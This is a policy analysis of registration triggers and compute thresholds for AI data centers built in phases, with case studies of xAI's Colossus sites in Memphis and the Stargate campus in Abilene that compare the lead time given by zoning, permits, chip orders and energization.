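# When to register an AI data center that is built in phases

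## The points at which a data center could be registered

An AI data center is a building, or a group of neighboring buildings, full of the specialized chips that companies use to train and run AI models. The largest now draw about as much power as a mid-sized city. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates their size from satellite images and permit files, ranks Colossus 2 in Memphis first by computing power, with the equivalent of about 1.1 million Nvidia H100s. (The H100 is a 2022 AI chip commonly used as a unit of computing power.) Sites this large open in parts, called phases, each of which enters service on its own date. Builders finish one hall, technicians fill it with chips and connect it to power, and it begins operating while the next hall is still under construction.

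A government that wants to register AI data centers needs a threshold, the size above which a facility must be registered, and a trigger, the event that starts the owner's duty to report. Years can pass between a developer's first zoning application and the day the site holds enough chips to exceed the threshold. If a rule sets only a size, the owner has to choose when in that period to register.

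### What a register would be for

The most obvious use of a register is to show where the computing power is. Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that governments may one day want to restrain AI development and could not do so without being able to locate the hardware. Locating it is easier now than it may be later, because relatively few large data centers hold the vast majority of AI chips, weighted by performance, and Barnett expects the hardware to spread if nobody intervenes.

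Outsiders can already do part of this work. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that Epoch's public database covers 46 percent of the AI computing capacity deployed worldwide, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent. The database leans toward American sites, so a US register would probably find fewer unknown sites than that figure suggests. It would still replace estimates with the operator's own numbers, and it could name the company using the chips, which Epoch often cannot learn because the rental deals are secret.

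An authority may also want time to act on what it learns, for instance by questioning the owner or inspecting a hall before its racks are filled. Registration after that would be too late.

A record can also be useful for rules that do not exist yet. McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024) make this case for a register of AI models in *AI Model Registries*, and much of it applies to buildings too. They point out that in other industries registration is often the first step toward legal action, because it identifies who is responsible. A company that registers must name an agent who can accept legal papers. A later rule on data centers would also need to identify who is responsible, and a campus can have one firm that owns the buildings, another that owns the chips and a third that uses them.

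These purposes call for different timing. According to its notice in the Federal Register (2024), the US Commerce Department proposed a reporting duty to learn how many American companies had the hardware to build powerful AI models, so that the defense industry could draw on them. A count like that can wait until the chips are running, but an inspection of an empty hall has to take place before they are installed.

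### Registration and permits

Registration here means a duty to put a facility on an official list with specified facts about it. The authority that keeps the list cannot refuse the facility. A permit is official permission that an activity legally requires, and the authority that issues it can refuse to grant it.

If an official learns of a campus only a week before it opens, the power to grant or refuse it a permit has lost most of its value. Epoch AI estimates that a site costs about $38 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment, including $12 billion for buildings, land and utility works. The owner could move the chips elsewhere, but a refusal would waste the buildings, and few officials would want to issue one.

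If the official only keeps a list, same-week notice works as well as two years' notice and probably produces a more accurate list. The case for early registration is therefore weak unless someone would use the extra time, for example to ask questions, arrange a visit, alert an agency that does have permit power, or draft a rule.

### What exists in the United States

As of early December 2026, the United States has no general register of AI computing capacity. The 2024 proposal to require quarterly reports on large computing clusters came closest. It was based on an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023. President Trump revoked that order on January 20, 2025, as the law firm Wiley reported in *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration’s AI EO* (2025), and the proposed rule never took effect.

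Federal activity since then has mostly concerned electricity. The Energy Information Administration (EIA), the federal energy statistics office, launched three voluntary pilot studies of data centers in March 2026 (EIA, 2026). In April it told two senators that it planned a mandatory survey, according to Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (2026). It formally proposed the survey on November 27. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) describes a yearly form for every data center designed for at least 1 megawatt of computing equipment, with an estimated 1,400 respondents and comments due by January 26, 2027. The notice leaves open whether companies would have to answer. The agency would publish only aggregate figures.

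Even if the survey goes ahead, it would give poor early warning because each round would collect data for the previous year. A hall that opened in February 2027 would first appear in a filing made in 2028. A House bill would require yearly environmental reports from AI data centers above 50 megawatts (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory*, 2026), but like the survey, it concerns a site's footprint and would not register computing capacity. Maksimov complains in *Information Is Power* (2026) that, for now, US operators do not even have a standard way to report the electricity they use.

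### Converting 10^20 op/s into chips

The threshold in the 2024 proposal can serve as a yardstick. The proposal would have covered any networked cluster with a theoretical maximum above 10^20 computational operations per second (op/s) for AI training.

Turning this into chips takes one division, but the answer depends on the precision of the arithmetic, meaning how many bits the chip uses to store each number. Shorter numbers are quicker to process. An H100 can perform about 0.99 × 10^15 op/s on 16-bit numbers and 1.979 × 10^15 op/s on 8-bit numbers, so:

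- at 16-bit precision, 10^20 ÷ (0.99 × 10^15) ≈ 101,000 H100s;
- at 8-bit precision, 10^20 ÷ (1.979 × 10^15) ≈ 50,500 H100s.

The proposed text did not specify the numerical precision at which to count computing capacity. An owner of 70,000 H100s could have counted at 8 bits and reported, or counted at 16 bits and not reported, and defended either choice. The phrase "theoretical maximum" favors counting at 8 bits, as does the fact that, to the best of Epoch AI's knowledge, most training runs for the most advanced models now use 8-bit numbers. At 8 bits, Colossus 2 is about 22 times the yardstick.

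### A campus of four halls

Take an invented campus with four halls on one network, each designed for 40,000 H100s.

| Halls open | H100s in place | op/s at 16-bit | op/s at 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40,000 | 4 × 10^19 | 8 × 10^19 |
| 2 | 80,000 | 8 × 10^19 | 1.6 × 10^20 |
| 3 | 120,000 | 1.2 × 10^20 | 2.4 × 10^20 |
| 4 | 160,000 | 1.6 × 10^20 | 3.2 × 10^20 |

When the developer applies for a permit to build all four halls, the planned capacity (the size of the campus once every intended phase is built) is 1.6 × 10^20 op/s at 16-bit precision, which is already over the threshold of 10^20. The installed capacity, meaning what is in place and able to run on a given day, is zero. It passes the threshold only when the third hall opens, or the second if 8-bit arithmetic counts. Until then, the owner could truthfully describe the campus as above or below the threshold.

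At the very largest sites, the first phase alone can exceed the threshold. If a campus with 22 times the threshold capacity is built as twenty equal halls, it passes the threshold as soon as the first hall is running. The authority may then never learn about the other nineteen halls, because a one-time duty to register would have ended with the first.

### The life of a campus, in order

A campus passes through a fairly regular series of events, and a lawmaker could hang the duty to register on any of them.

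The first point is land and zoning, when the developer secures a site and asks the local government to allow the use. This is the earliest an outsider could hear of the project, and little is known about it yet. Until someone clears the land, Epoch AI often cannot tell how many buildings the site will have.

The developer also asks a utility for power. Maksimov explains that the operator then states peak demand, the most power the site will need at its connection point. An authority reading the request would learn how many megawatts the site needs but would have to guess what chips it will hold. That guess can be far off, because newer chips do far more work per megawatt. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* projects that computing capacity at one Nebraska site will grow about four and a half times by the third quarter of 2028, from 199,000 to 904,000 H100-equivalents, while power for its computing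 equipment rises by two thirds, from 237 to 395 megawatts.

The air permit usually contains much more detail. Data centers keep diesel generators for blackouts, and the owner normally needs a permit for them because they pollute. The application lists the generators and the capacity of each, and may include blueprints, an address and the number of planned buildings. It is a good source on planned capacity because the generators are often sized to power the whole site, but it is becoming less reliable as backup capacity at the largest sites increasingly falls well short of peak demand.

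Groundbreaking is the first event anyone can check by satellite. Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites are sharp enough to show land clearing, and a new one arrives roughly every three days, weather permitting. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) covers sites that took, or were expected to take, between 1 and 3.6 years to go from the start of construction to one gigawatt of power. Work can still stop after groundbreaking, as when the second phase of Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin paused in January 2025.

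A data center could next be registered when its chips are ordered, at which point its computing capacity is no longer a projection. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues for tracking chips instead of buildings because most data centers hold no AI chips, so a rule aimed at buildings would cover many irrelevant ones, including some that run classified government networks. Its supporting figure, that more than 80 percent of data-center power goes to work other than AI, dates from 2024 and has probably dropped. A trigger tied to chips has two weaknesses. An order does not fix a location, since a company can buy 160,000 chips and spread them over five sites. The notice is also short if the duty to register starts at the sale, since Epoch AI assumes about one quarter between a chip's sale and its use.

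Energization is the moment a hall first receives electric power for use. By default, Epoch AI assumes this happens about 150 days after the roof is on, which allows time to fit out the interior, install racks and connect the network. First full use comes when all the chips in the hall can run. The two events are easy to confuse because some companies call a site "operational" on the day it draws power, and others on the day the computing cluster comes online.

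The last stage, which can also restart the sequence, is expansion, when the owner adds a hall or replaces old chips with better ones. Judging by Omaha's numbers, a chip swap alone could push a site over a threshold in op/s with no new land and little new power, and so without a new filing to any of the offices that handled the earlier stages.

The table uses hypothetical dates for the four-hall campus. Lead time is the number of days from when the authority receives the notice to when the facility crosses the threshold, rounded to the nearest ten.

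| Possible trigger | Month | Lead time, 16-bit count | Lead time, 8-bit count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoning application | 0 | 850 days | 760 days |
| Power request | 4 | 730 days | 640 days |
| Air permit application | 8 | 610 days | 520 days |
| Groundbreaking | 12 | 490 days | 400 days |
| Chip order for all halls | 18 | 300 days | 210 days |
| First hall opens | 22 | 180 days | 90 days |
| Second hall opens | 25 | 90 days | 0 days |
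| Third hall opens | 28 | 0 days | 90 days late |

### Four tests

The earliest trigger always does best on lead time, but not always on the other three tests that matter in comparing actual rules.

But a later registration is more accurate. In month 0 the developer of the four halls may not have chosen a chip, and any figure in op/s is a forecast. By month 28 the owner can count the racks. An early notice can still be useful if the owner must correct it later, so a register's accuracy depends on its update rules as well as its trigger.

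A third test is how many notices concern projects that are never built. SynMax, a company that sells construction-tracking data, reports that nearly 600 projects totaling more than 30 gigawatts were once announced to come online in 2026, and that about 200, totaling around 10 gigawatts, now look likely to. This is a vendor's count, and the gap overstates how many projects will never be built, since some that miss 2026 may open in 2027. Still, an official who registered projects when they were announced would have about three files for every site likely to open on schedule.

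It is harder to say how easily a developer could avoid registration at each point on the timeline. The largest sites, such as those above 100,000 H100-equivalents, "are hard to hide," according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, and governments could locate large ones within days or weeks. Smaller sites can be easier to hide. Epoch AI notes that a standard Amazon building can house tens of thousands of the company's own AI chips with no obvious cooling fans visible from outside.

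Disputing a data center's size or date is easier than hiding it. The developer of the four halls could apply for two now and two later, declare 8 × 10^19 op/s each time at 16-bit precision, and never file a plan that exceeds the threshold. This would be harder if registration depended on installed chips instead of stated intentions, but regulators would lose the lead time. How often companies would try this is unknown. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) counts the 2023 order as proof that an agency can administer such reporting, but adds that nobody has tested the accuracy and completeness of the reports against a company determined to evade them.

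## xAI's Colossus in Memphis: from empty building to full cluster in months

In the summer of 2024 xAI, the AI company Elon Musk had launched a year earlier, put 100,000 H100s into a former Electrolux factory in Memphis, Tennessee, and named the site Colossus. In 2025 it bought a warehouse in the same part of the city and began Colossus 2, which is now several times larger. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, acquired xAI in February 2026, so newer records name the owner as SpaceXAI. The invented four-hall campus had 400 days between groundbreaking and the 10^20 op/s yardstick, counted at 8-bit precision, compared with between 109 and 131 days for Colossus.

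### What officials and residents knew

xAI began planning the project with Memphis officials in early March 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *Elon Musk's xAI to Develop New Supercomputer in Memphis* (2024). Few other people heard about it. The mayor, the chamber of commerce and the power utilities knew, and the city utility's officials signed non-disclosure agreements, according to Michigan Public's *How Memphis became a battleground over Elon Musk's xAI supercomputer* (2024).

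Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* dates the start of work to April 24, 2024, when xAI added a road to the site. The chamber publicly announced the project 42 days later, on June 5, and the chamber's chief executive declined to give the location, citing security. Yolanda Cooper-Sutton, the council member for the site's district, learned of the project from the evening news. Other council members had heard the night before or the same day.

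The planned size became public almost at once, when The Daily Memphian's *Other Musk companies could consider Memphis; supercomputer will use 100K Nvidia chips* (2024) reported on June 7 that the cluster would use 100,000 Nvidia chips. An official who read the local paper would have known the city and the planned size about three months before the cluster was complete.

### Checking the 122, 19 and 92 days

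Three numbers made the project famous, and all of them come from xAI or its chip supplier.

The 122-day figure comes from Musk, who wrote in a post on September 2, 2024, reproduced in Fortune (2024), that xAI had brought 100,000 H100s online that weekend, 122 days after starting. Counting back from the post gives a start date of May 3. Epoch dates the start of road work to nine days earlier, which makes the build 131 days, so Musk's figure is a reasonably good measure of work on the site. It leaves out the negotiations since March and the original construction of the factory. SpaceX's *S-1/A*, the prospectus for its share offering, repeats the number. This is stronger evidence than a post because a company is legally answerable for what it tells investors, but it is still the builder's own account. Epoch also dates the full 100,000 to September 2, probably because of Musk's post, so it doesn't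 independently confirm that every chip was running that day.

NVIDIA (2024), which supplied the chips and the network, reported that training began 19 days after the first rack arrived, but gave neither date. Measured AI's *xAI's Colossus Cluster* reports that the site came online in July 2024. If training began that month, the first rack arrived between June 12 and July 12. Epoch still counts only 25,000 H100s on August 11, so xAI must have started training on a fraction of the cluster.

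xAI's figure for the second phase is harder to defend. *Our gigafactory of compute* reports that the cluster doubled to 200,000 chips in 92 days. Counted from September 2, 2024, the date of the first 100,000, those 92 days would end on December 3. Epoch dates the 200,000 to February 17, 2025, 168 days after the first 100,000. xAI's page also puts full scale in February, 276 days after groundbreaking and so 154 days after the 122-day first phase. The 92 days must therefore start later, when work on the second phase began. Counting back from February 17 gives a start of November 17, but NVIDIA described the doubling as under way on October 28.

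SpaceX's figures for Colossus 2 have the same problem. SpaceX says it brought the first cluster online in 91 days and the next in 64. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* gives 233 days from the first land clearing to the first cluster, and 169 from the first cluster to the second. The timing of satellite images may explain part of that second gap, but Epoch still counted only one cluster on January 13, 2026, 86 days after its date for the first. The company's figures seem to cover the fitting-out of a phase but not the preparation. They still matter for a register, because a duty to register that began only with fitting-out would give about two to four months' notice.

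### Colossus 2 and the state of both sites

xAI's larger plans became public on December 4, 2024, when it announced an expansion to more than a million GPUs (the general name for chips like the H100), according to Greater Memphis Chamber's *xAI Memphis Announces Expansion Of Supercomputer with Addition Of Tech Companies* (2024). Land clearing began beside the warehouse on February 28, 2025. The chamber announced the purchase on March 7, a date that comes from SELC's *Inside Memphis' fight against xAI*, a timeline by an environmental law group that is suing the company.

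Outside observers disagreed about when the site started running. Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed* cited SemiAnalysis as saying that 200 megawatts were running six months after the March purchase. Epoch saw enough chillers for about 200 megawatts in an image from September 8, but counted no chips as working by then. It counted the first cluster, 110,000 of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips, as working from October 19.

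Since then, the company's power figures have been well above outside estimates. On January 17, 2026, Musk posted that Colossus 2 was the first gigawatt training cluster. 3DTested reported that satellite images suggested about 350 megawatts of cooling, and Epoch had estimated 239 megawatts for computing equipment four days before the post. SpaceX later told investors that the two Memphis sites together had reached 1.0 gigawatt by March 31, counting the rated power of every installed chip. Epoch's early-April estimates for the two sites add up to 830 megawatts.

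In late September Musk said that Colossus 2 was running 110,000 GB200s and 440,000 of the successor GB300. He also announced 660,000 more GB300s in three equal batches, due that weekend, at the end of November and by the end of December, according to 凤凰网's *上线66万英伟达Blackwell GPU！马斯克要把Colossus 2建成全球最大AI数据中心* (2026), a Chinese news report. Adding the roughly 230,000 chips at Colossus 1 gives the total of 1.44 million that Morales (2026) reported in *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year*.

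Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) still listed Colossus 2 at 946 megawatts in early November, the same as in June. Epoch AI has since raised that figure to 1,246 megawatts, enough for roughly 130,000 to 145,000 more GB300s at its own ratio of power to chips. Musk's schedule implied several times that many by the end of November, so either the chips were late or Epoch AI's count lagged behind the installations. Colossus 1 has hardly changed and holds the equivalent of about 276,000 H100s. Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to use all of that capacity.

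### When each site crossed 10^20 op/s

The table converts Epoch's estimates at the H100's speed for each precision. The 16-bit column is approximate once newer chips join the mix.

| Date | Site | H100-equivalents | op/s at 8-bit | op/s at 16-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aug 11, 2024 | Colossus 1 | 25,000 | 4.9 × 10^19 | 2.5 × 10^19 |
| Sep 2, 2024 | Colossus 1 | 100,000 | 2.0 × 10^20 | 9.9 × 10^19 |
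| Feb 17, 2025 | Colossus 1 | 200,000 | 4.0 × 10^20 | 2.0 × 10^20 |
| Jul 22, 2025 | Colossus 1 | 276,000 | 5.5 × 10^20 | 2.7 × 10^20 |
| Sep 8, 2025 | Colossus 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Oct 19, 2025 | Colossus 2 | 278,000 | 5.5 × 10^20 | 2.8 × 10^20 |
| Apr 6, 2026 | Colossus 2 | 556,000 | 1.1 × 10^21 | 5.5 × 10^20 |
| Jun 15, 2026 | Colossus 2 | 1,112,000 | 2.2 × 10^21 | 1.1 × 10^21 |

At 8-bit precision, Colossus 1 crossed the yardstick between August 11 and September 2, 2024. If chips arrived at a steady pace, it crossed around August 18.

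At 16-bit precision, a cluster of exactly 100,000 H100s falls one percent short of the threshold. If Colossus 1 started with exactly that many, it crossed the threshold between September 2, 2024 and February 17, 2025. It probably crossed early in that range, since about a thousand more chips would have been enough and the doubling was under way by October 28. But SpaceX describes the first cluster as "approximately 100,000" processors, so the site may already have been over the threshold on the day Musk announced it.

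The choice between 8-bit and 16-bit precision made little difference at Colossus 2. Crossing the threshold takes about 20,000 GB200s at 8 bits and about 40,000 at 16, both far fewer than the 110,000 in the first cluster. At either precision, the site crossed it between September 8 and October 19, 2025.

### Lead time from each possible trigger

Each range below runs from the earliest to the latest date on which the site could have crossed.

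| Site | Possible trigger | Date | Lead time in days, 8-bit | Lead time in days, 16-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1 | Talks with city officials | early March 2024 | about 160–180 | about 180–350 |
| Colossus 1 | Road work | Apr 24, 2024 | 109–131 | 131–299 |
| Colossus 1 | Start implied by "122 days" | May 3, 2024 | 100–122 | 122–290 |
| Colossus 1 | Public announcement | Jun 5, 2024 | 67–89 | 89–257 |
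| Colossus 1 | Local approvals | after Jun 5, 2024 | under 89 | under 257 |
| Colossus 1 | First rack | Jun 12 – Jul 12, 2024 | 30–82 | 52–250 |
| Colossus 1 | Approval of full grid power | after Sep 11, 2024 | at least 9 late | under 159, or late |
| Colossus 2 | Expansion announced | Dec 4, 2024 | 278–319 | 278–319 |
| Colossus 2 | Land clearing | Feb 28, 2025 | 192–233 | 192–233 |
| Colossus 2 | Purchase announced | Mar 7, 2025 | 185–226 | 185–226 |
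| Colossus 2 | Chillers for about 200 MW in place | Sep 8, 2025 | 0–41 | 0–41 |

The entry for local approvals is only an upper limit. The Greater Memphis Chamber's June 5 press release, *Velocity Meets Potency* (2024), describes the project as still awaiting approval from the county's economic development agency, the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) and other authorities. Road work had begun six weeks earlier. The mayor later said that xAI had chosen not to take tax incentives, which presumably removed one occasion for a public vote.

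Grid power would have been the worst registration trigger for Colossus 1. The city utility had cleared 50 megawatts, and the other 100 that xAI wanted needed approval from TVA, the federal utility. On September 11, 2024, nine days after Musk announced the complete cluster, Michigan Public reported that TVA was still reviewing the request. Epoch estimates that the cluster's computing equipment alone needed 139 megawatts. Gas turbines helped fill the gap (a later section covers their permits). xAI did not wait for the grid with Colossus 2 either.

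The best notice of Colossus 2 was a December 2024 press release, which came at least 278 days before the crossing and gave a planned number of chips. But xAI didn't have to issue it, and a company that wanted less attention could have said nothing until the purchase or later.

### Reuse of an existing building

xAI started Colossus 1 with a leased 785,000-square-foot factory that already had a cooling tower, air conditioning and heavy electrical feeds. When the chamber announced the project, the head of the city utility praised the reuse of the factory's existing connections. Rules tied to construction assume instead that a developer clears land and puts up a building, and that this takes a long time. SpaceX gives two years as the industry benchmark for a 100-megawatt data center on undeveloped land.

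A trigger worded as "groundbreaking" or "construction of a new building" might never have applied to Colossus. xAI uses the word "groundbreaking" for May 2024, but the factory had already been standing for years. If the law counted fitting-out as construction, the owner could still argue that construction began with the road, on the date implied by Musk's 122 days, or with the first rack. Those dates are up to 79 days apart, a large share of such a short build. Energization would be no clearer as a trigger, since a former factory may have had live power all along.

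Satellite images are also less useful than usual. At Colossus 1 the first outside sign was a road, which could have served any new tenant. At Colossus 2 the clearing beside the warehouse was easier to see, but only the cooling equipment made the project's size clear, and by September 8, 2025 the first cluster was at most 41 days away.

Requiring registration at the lease or purchase would solve part of this. At Colossus 2 it would have given at least 185 days' notice, counted from the chamber's announcement. A lease alone doesn't show what the tenant will install, so the duty would have to fall on the company that plans to put chips in the building, once its plans exceed the threshold. An authority would have trouble proving when the plans passed that point. At Colossus 1 the obvious evidence would have been the talks with the utility, which were confidential.

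### Whether the expansions were new events

If xAI had registered Colossus 1 only once, in August 2024, listing the chips then in place, the entry would now be wrong about the number and type of chips and the company using them.

Registering planned capacity would have held up only slightly better. The December 2024 plan was for more than a million GPUs, but by September 2026 Musk was describing 1.44 million across the two sites.

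One alternative is to require a new notice whenever a site grows by 10^20 op/s. At 8-bit precision, every later step in the table qualifies, including the 30,000 GB200s that xAI added to Colossus 1 in July 2025. Read literally, the rule would have required xAI to file 22 notices for Colossus 2 by June 2026, eleven of them for a single expansion. Requiring notice at each doubling would mean fewer notices. It would have covered the growth of Colossus 1 to 200,000 chips and both later steps at Colossus 2, but missed the July 2025 addition, which was larger than the 8-bit threshold on its own.

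Either rule should measure growth from the highest level already reported. In September 2025 Epoch cut its estimate for Colossus 1 to 209,000 H100-equivalents after xAI removed some of the chillers, and by November the estimate was back at 276,000. A rule that measured from the low point would count this recovery as a new expansion of 1.3 × 10^20 op/s, though xAI had added no chips.

An expansion notice would also arrive late if it were due only when work on the new phase began, since SpaceX says the second cluster at Colossus 2 took 64 days. Announcing the next phase takes an owner little effort once the chips are on order, so the notice could be due then.

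Under a rule that registers each facility once, xAI could have argued that Colossus 2 was already covered, because the December 2024 announcement presented the million-chip plan as growth of the existing Colossus. Epoch keeps separate records for the two sites, although it normally treats buildings within about 10 kilometers of each other as one data center. The question of whether a new site is an expansion came up again in November 2026, when Musk announced two more sites, Gun Range and Spam, as part of Colossus 2, according to ServerNews' *Spam и Gun Range* (2026). Both are in Southaven, Mississippi, so a Tennessee register would not cover them.

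## The Stargate campus in Abilene: several buildings and several companies

In Memphis, xAI took over the building, bought the chips and trained its own models on them, so a duty to register Colossus would at first have fallen on xAI whatever the trigger. In Abilene, Texas, several companies share that work. The campus is the flagship of Stargate, the data-center program that OpenAI launched in January 2025 with the cloud provider Oracle and the investment company SoftBank. It has eight buildings and a planned capacity of about 1.2 gigawatts. Each building holds roughly 50,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips, equivalent to 127,000 H100s, and so exceeds 10^20 op/s on its own at either precision.

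### How the campus grew

Developers first planned the site for mining cryptocurrency, according to O'Brien's *Microsoft is picking up a Texas data center project OpenAI didn't want* (2026). Land clearing for the AI campus began on May 31, 2024, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*. On July 18 the developer, Crusoe (2024), announced a 200-megawatt data center, with plans to expand, on a 1.2-gigawatt campus. In March 2025 Crusoe (2025) announced a second phase, which would add six buildings to the first two and bring the total to 1.2 gigawatts by mid-2026. Crusoe did not name a tenant in that announcement, although Stargate had been public for two months.

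Oracle began delivering GB200 racks in June 2025. At the end of September, Crusoe announced that the first two buildings were online (Converge Digest), but a satellite image from that week showed trucks and construction equipment around building 2, and Epoch AI counts only building 1 as fully operational by then. Crusoe (2026) also says it built and energized both buildings in under a year. That may be true of the power supply, but the claim doesn't cover the other six buildings, so the table below gives dates of full operation instead of energization.

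Texas keeps something close to a per-building register. Under the state's disability access program, builders file an entry for each large project, with planned start and completion dates. For example, the interior of building 1 has its own entry on the Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation's *Architectural Barriers Project Details Page* (2024).

| Building | State entry filed | Planned completion | Full operation (Epoch AI's estimate) | Days from filing to operation |
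|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sep 4, 2024 | Sep 15, 2025 | Sep 26, 2025 | 387 |
| 2 | Dec 16, 2024 | Dec 24, 2025 | Dec 24, 2025 | 373 |
| 3 | Feb 13, 2025 | Mar 21, 2026 | May 23, 2026 | 464 |
| 4 | Mar 10, 2025 | Mar 21, 2026 | May 23, 2026 | 439 |
| 5 | Apr 17, 2025 | Nov 26, 2026 | by Sep 10, 2026 | up to 511 |
| 6 | Apr 17, 2025 | Dec 21, 2026 | by Sep 10, 2026 | up to 511 |
| 7 | May 14, 2025 | Jun 2, 2026 | about Nov 1, 2026 | about 536 |
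| 8 | May 14, 2025 | Jun 22, 2026 | about Nov 1, 2026 | about 536 |

The entries for buildings 1, 2, 7 and 8 cover the interior work, and the others cover construction. Building 2 can't be used to check the filing's accuracy, because Epoch took the building's date from the department's entry. The date for building 4 is probably too early, because Oracle reported on June 10, 2026, that it had delivered 42 percent of the campus's capacity, which is about three and a third buildings.

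By September 10 Oracle had delivered six buildings, or 75 percent of the campus, including 131,000 chips in the latest quarter, according to Constellation Research's *Oracle Q1 strong and so is capital expenditures*. Those chips raised the share delivered from 42 to 75 percent, which implies about 400,000 chips for the whole campus, consistent with 50,000 per building. Clay Magouyrk, one of Oracle's two chief executives, also said that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had trained at Abilene. If a register listed only finished campuses, it would have had no entry for Abilene when GPT-6 Astra, one of the year's strongest models, came out.

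It is uncertain whether all eight buildings are running in early December 2026. In September, Oracle gave no date for the last two. Epoch estimates November 1, based on how long building 3 took to start operating from a similar stage. If that estimate is right, the campus has the equivalent of about 1.02 million H100s, or 2.0 × 10^21 op/s at 8-bit precision, which is twenty times the yardstick.

### Who does what

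Lancium, an energy technology company, developed the campus site and arranged its 1.2-gigawatt grid connection. Crusoe designed and built the data centers and financed the first two through a $3.4 billion joint venture with the investment firms Blue Owl and Primary Digital Infrastructure, as the law firm Paul Hastings (2024) announced. Oracle owns the chips and rents out their computing power, which OpenAI uses.

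A registration trigger early in the project would therefore have applied to Crusoe, and one at delivery or first use would have applied to Oracle or OpenAI. The table shows the number of days from each event to September 26, 2025, when building 1 was full.

| Possible trigger | Company that acted | Date | Days before building 1 was full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land clearing | Crusoe | May 31, 2024 | 483 |
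| Funding of the first two buildings | Crusoe and two investors | Oct 16, 2024 (announced) | 345 |
| First racks delivered | Oracle | June 2025 | 88–117 |
| First use | OpenAI | June 2025 | 88–117 |

The date of first use comes from Oracle's *Abilene, Texas Data Center*, which dates the first AI workloads to less than a year after construction began.

The building crossed the threshold of 10^20 op/s before it was full. If chips arrived at a steady pace, it did so between mid-July and early August 2025 at 8-bit precision, and in the first days of September at 16-bit. Land clearing would then have given 413 to 430 days' notice at 8-bit precision, compared with 109 to 131 days from the road work at Colossus 1. A notice from Oracle when the first rack arrived would have given five to seven weeks.

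The air permits add another name, the Abilene Data Center Campus Master Association. It applied for five gas turbines of 34.1 megawatts each, according to the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality's *Plain Language Summary for New Source Review (NSR) Initial Application*. Crusoe applied for further generating equipment at the same coordinates, according to the commission's other summary. Both summaries list the site as the Longhorn Data Center, and neither mentions Oracle, OpenAI or any chip.

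The state's building entries, which use the project names Ludicrous and Plaid, are no better on this point. Three weeks after the Stargate launch, the department's entry for building 3 listed Crusoe Energy Systems as the owner and the tenant as "Not Assigned." Crusoe may have left the field blank, but nothing on the form required the company to fill it in later.

If a rule put the duty to register on "the owner of the data center," each company could claim that the duty belonged to another. Crusoe could say that it has buildings but no computing capacity, Oracle that it has chips but no building, and OpenAI that it only rents. Crusoe would be the best choice to file the first notice, because it was there from the first land clearing and stayed when customers changed, but only Oracle could give an exact count of the chips. A rule could require the developer to open the entry and the chip owner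 to complete it before the first rack arrives. If the developer were liable until the chip owner signed, it would have a reason to write the chip owner's duty into the lease.

### How accurate an early entry would have been

Crusoe and its partners published enough in 2024 and early 2025 to reconstruct what an entry from the permit stage would have contained.

| Fact | Early figure | What followed |
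|---|---|---|
| Power, buildings 1 and 2 | 206 MW (October 2024) | 206 MW |
| Power, whole campus | 1.2 GW (July 2024) | 1.2 GW, due by the end of 2026 |
| Chips per building | up to 100,000 (July 2024) | about 50,000 |
| First two buildings in use | from the first half of 2025 (October 2024) | one full in September 2025, the other in December |
| Other six buildings complete | mid-2026 (March 2025) | four by September 2026, two about November |
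| Firms between Crusoe and OpenAI | Oracle, then Microsoft | Oracle |

The early power figures were right at least for buildings 1 and 2, where they match Epoch AI's estimate for the finished buildings. At 103 megawatts each, the eight buildings total 824 megawatts, which covers only the computing equipment. The 1,200-megawatt figure also includes cooling and everything else, so an official who divided it by 103 would have wrongly expected eleven or twelve buildings. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) notes that power figures for the Stargate sites have mixed the two measures.

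insideHPC's *Crusoe to Build 200MW AI Data Center* (2024) gives the original plan as up to 100,000 GPUs per building but doesn't name the model. By March 2025 Crusoe had halved this to 50,000 and named the GB200. Its release refers to 50,000 "GB200 NVL72s," but an NVL72 is a rack of 72 GPUs, so anyone who took this literally would have registered 3.6 million chips per building.

The 2024 plan was closer on computing speed. An official who assumed H100s would have entered 100,000 H100-equivalents per building, about a fifth less than the 127,000 that Oracle installed. Oracle used fewer but faster chips, and the two differences happened to nearly cancel out. If the threshold were near that level, an error of a fifth could still decide whether a building was covered.

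An official who assumed that the gas plant matched the campus's whole load would have underestimated the campus's size. Floodlight's *This permit, common for dry cleaners, is now being used* gives the plant's capacity as 360 megawatts, which is 30 percent of the campus's planned power. Crusoe presented the turbines as backup, but OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said during a 2025 visit, "We're burning gas to run this data center." In April 2026, Epoch described the supply as a mix of gas and grid power.

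The state's completion dates were too early for some buildings and too late for others. Buildings 3 and 4 looked complete from above on March 24, 2026, three days after the planned date, but needed at least another two months to reach full operation. Oracle took delivery of building 5 at least 77 days before its planned completion, while fit-out of buildings 7 and 8 continued in late July, weeks after their planned dates in June. Even so, the state received every entry more than a year before the building was fully running. With that much notice, errors of a few months matter less, because an official who wants to inspect an empty hall can call the developer for a new date.

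The companies were the least stable part of the entry. Data Center Dynamics reports that Oracle originally planned to lease the site from Crusoe and sublease it to Microsoft, for OpenAI to use. Under Stargate, Microsoft was no longer part of this arrangement, but it later became a neighbor of the site.

### The expansion that changed tenants

Oracle and OpenAI also planned to extend the campus to 2.1 gigawatts. Epoch AI's *Crusoe Abilene Expansion* dates the first land clearing for the extension to November 2, 2025. On December 17 the state registered a ninth data center of 738,382 square feet, along with a core building to serve the expansion, according to Zabalist's *Abilene Building 9* (2025).

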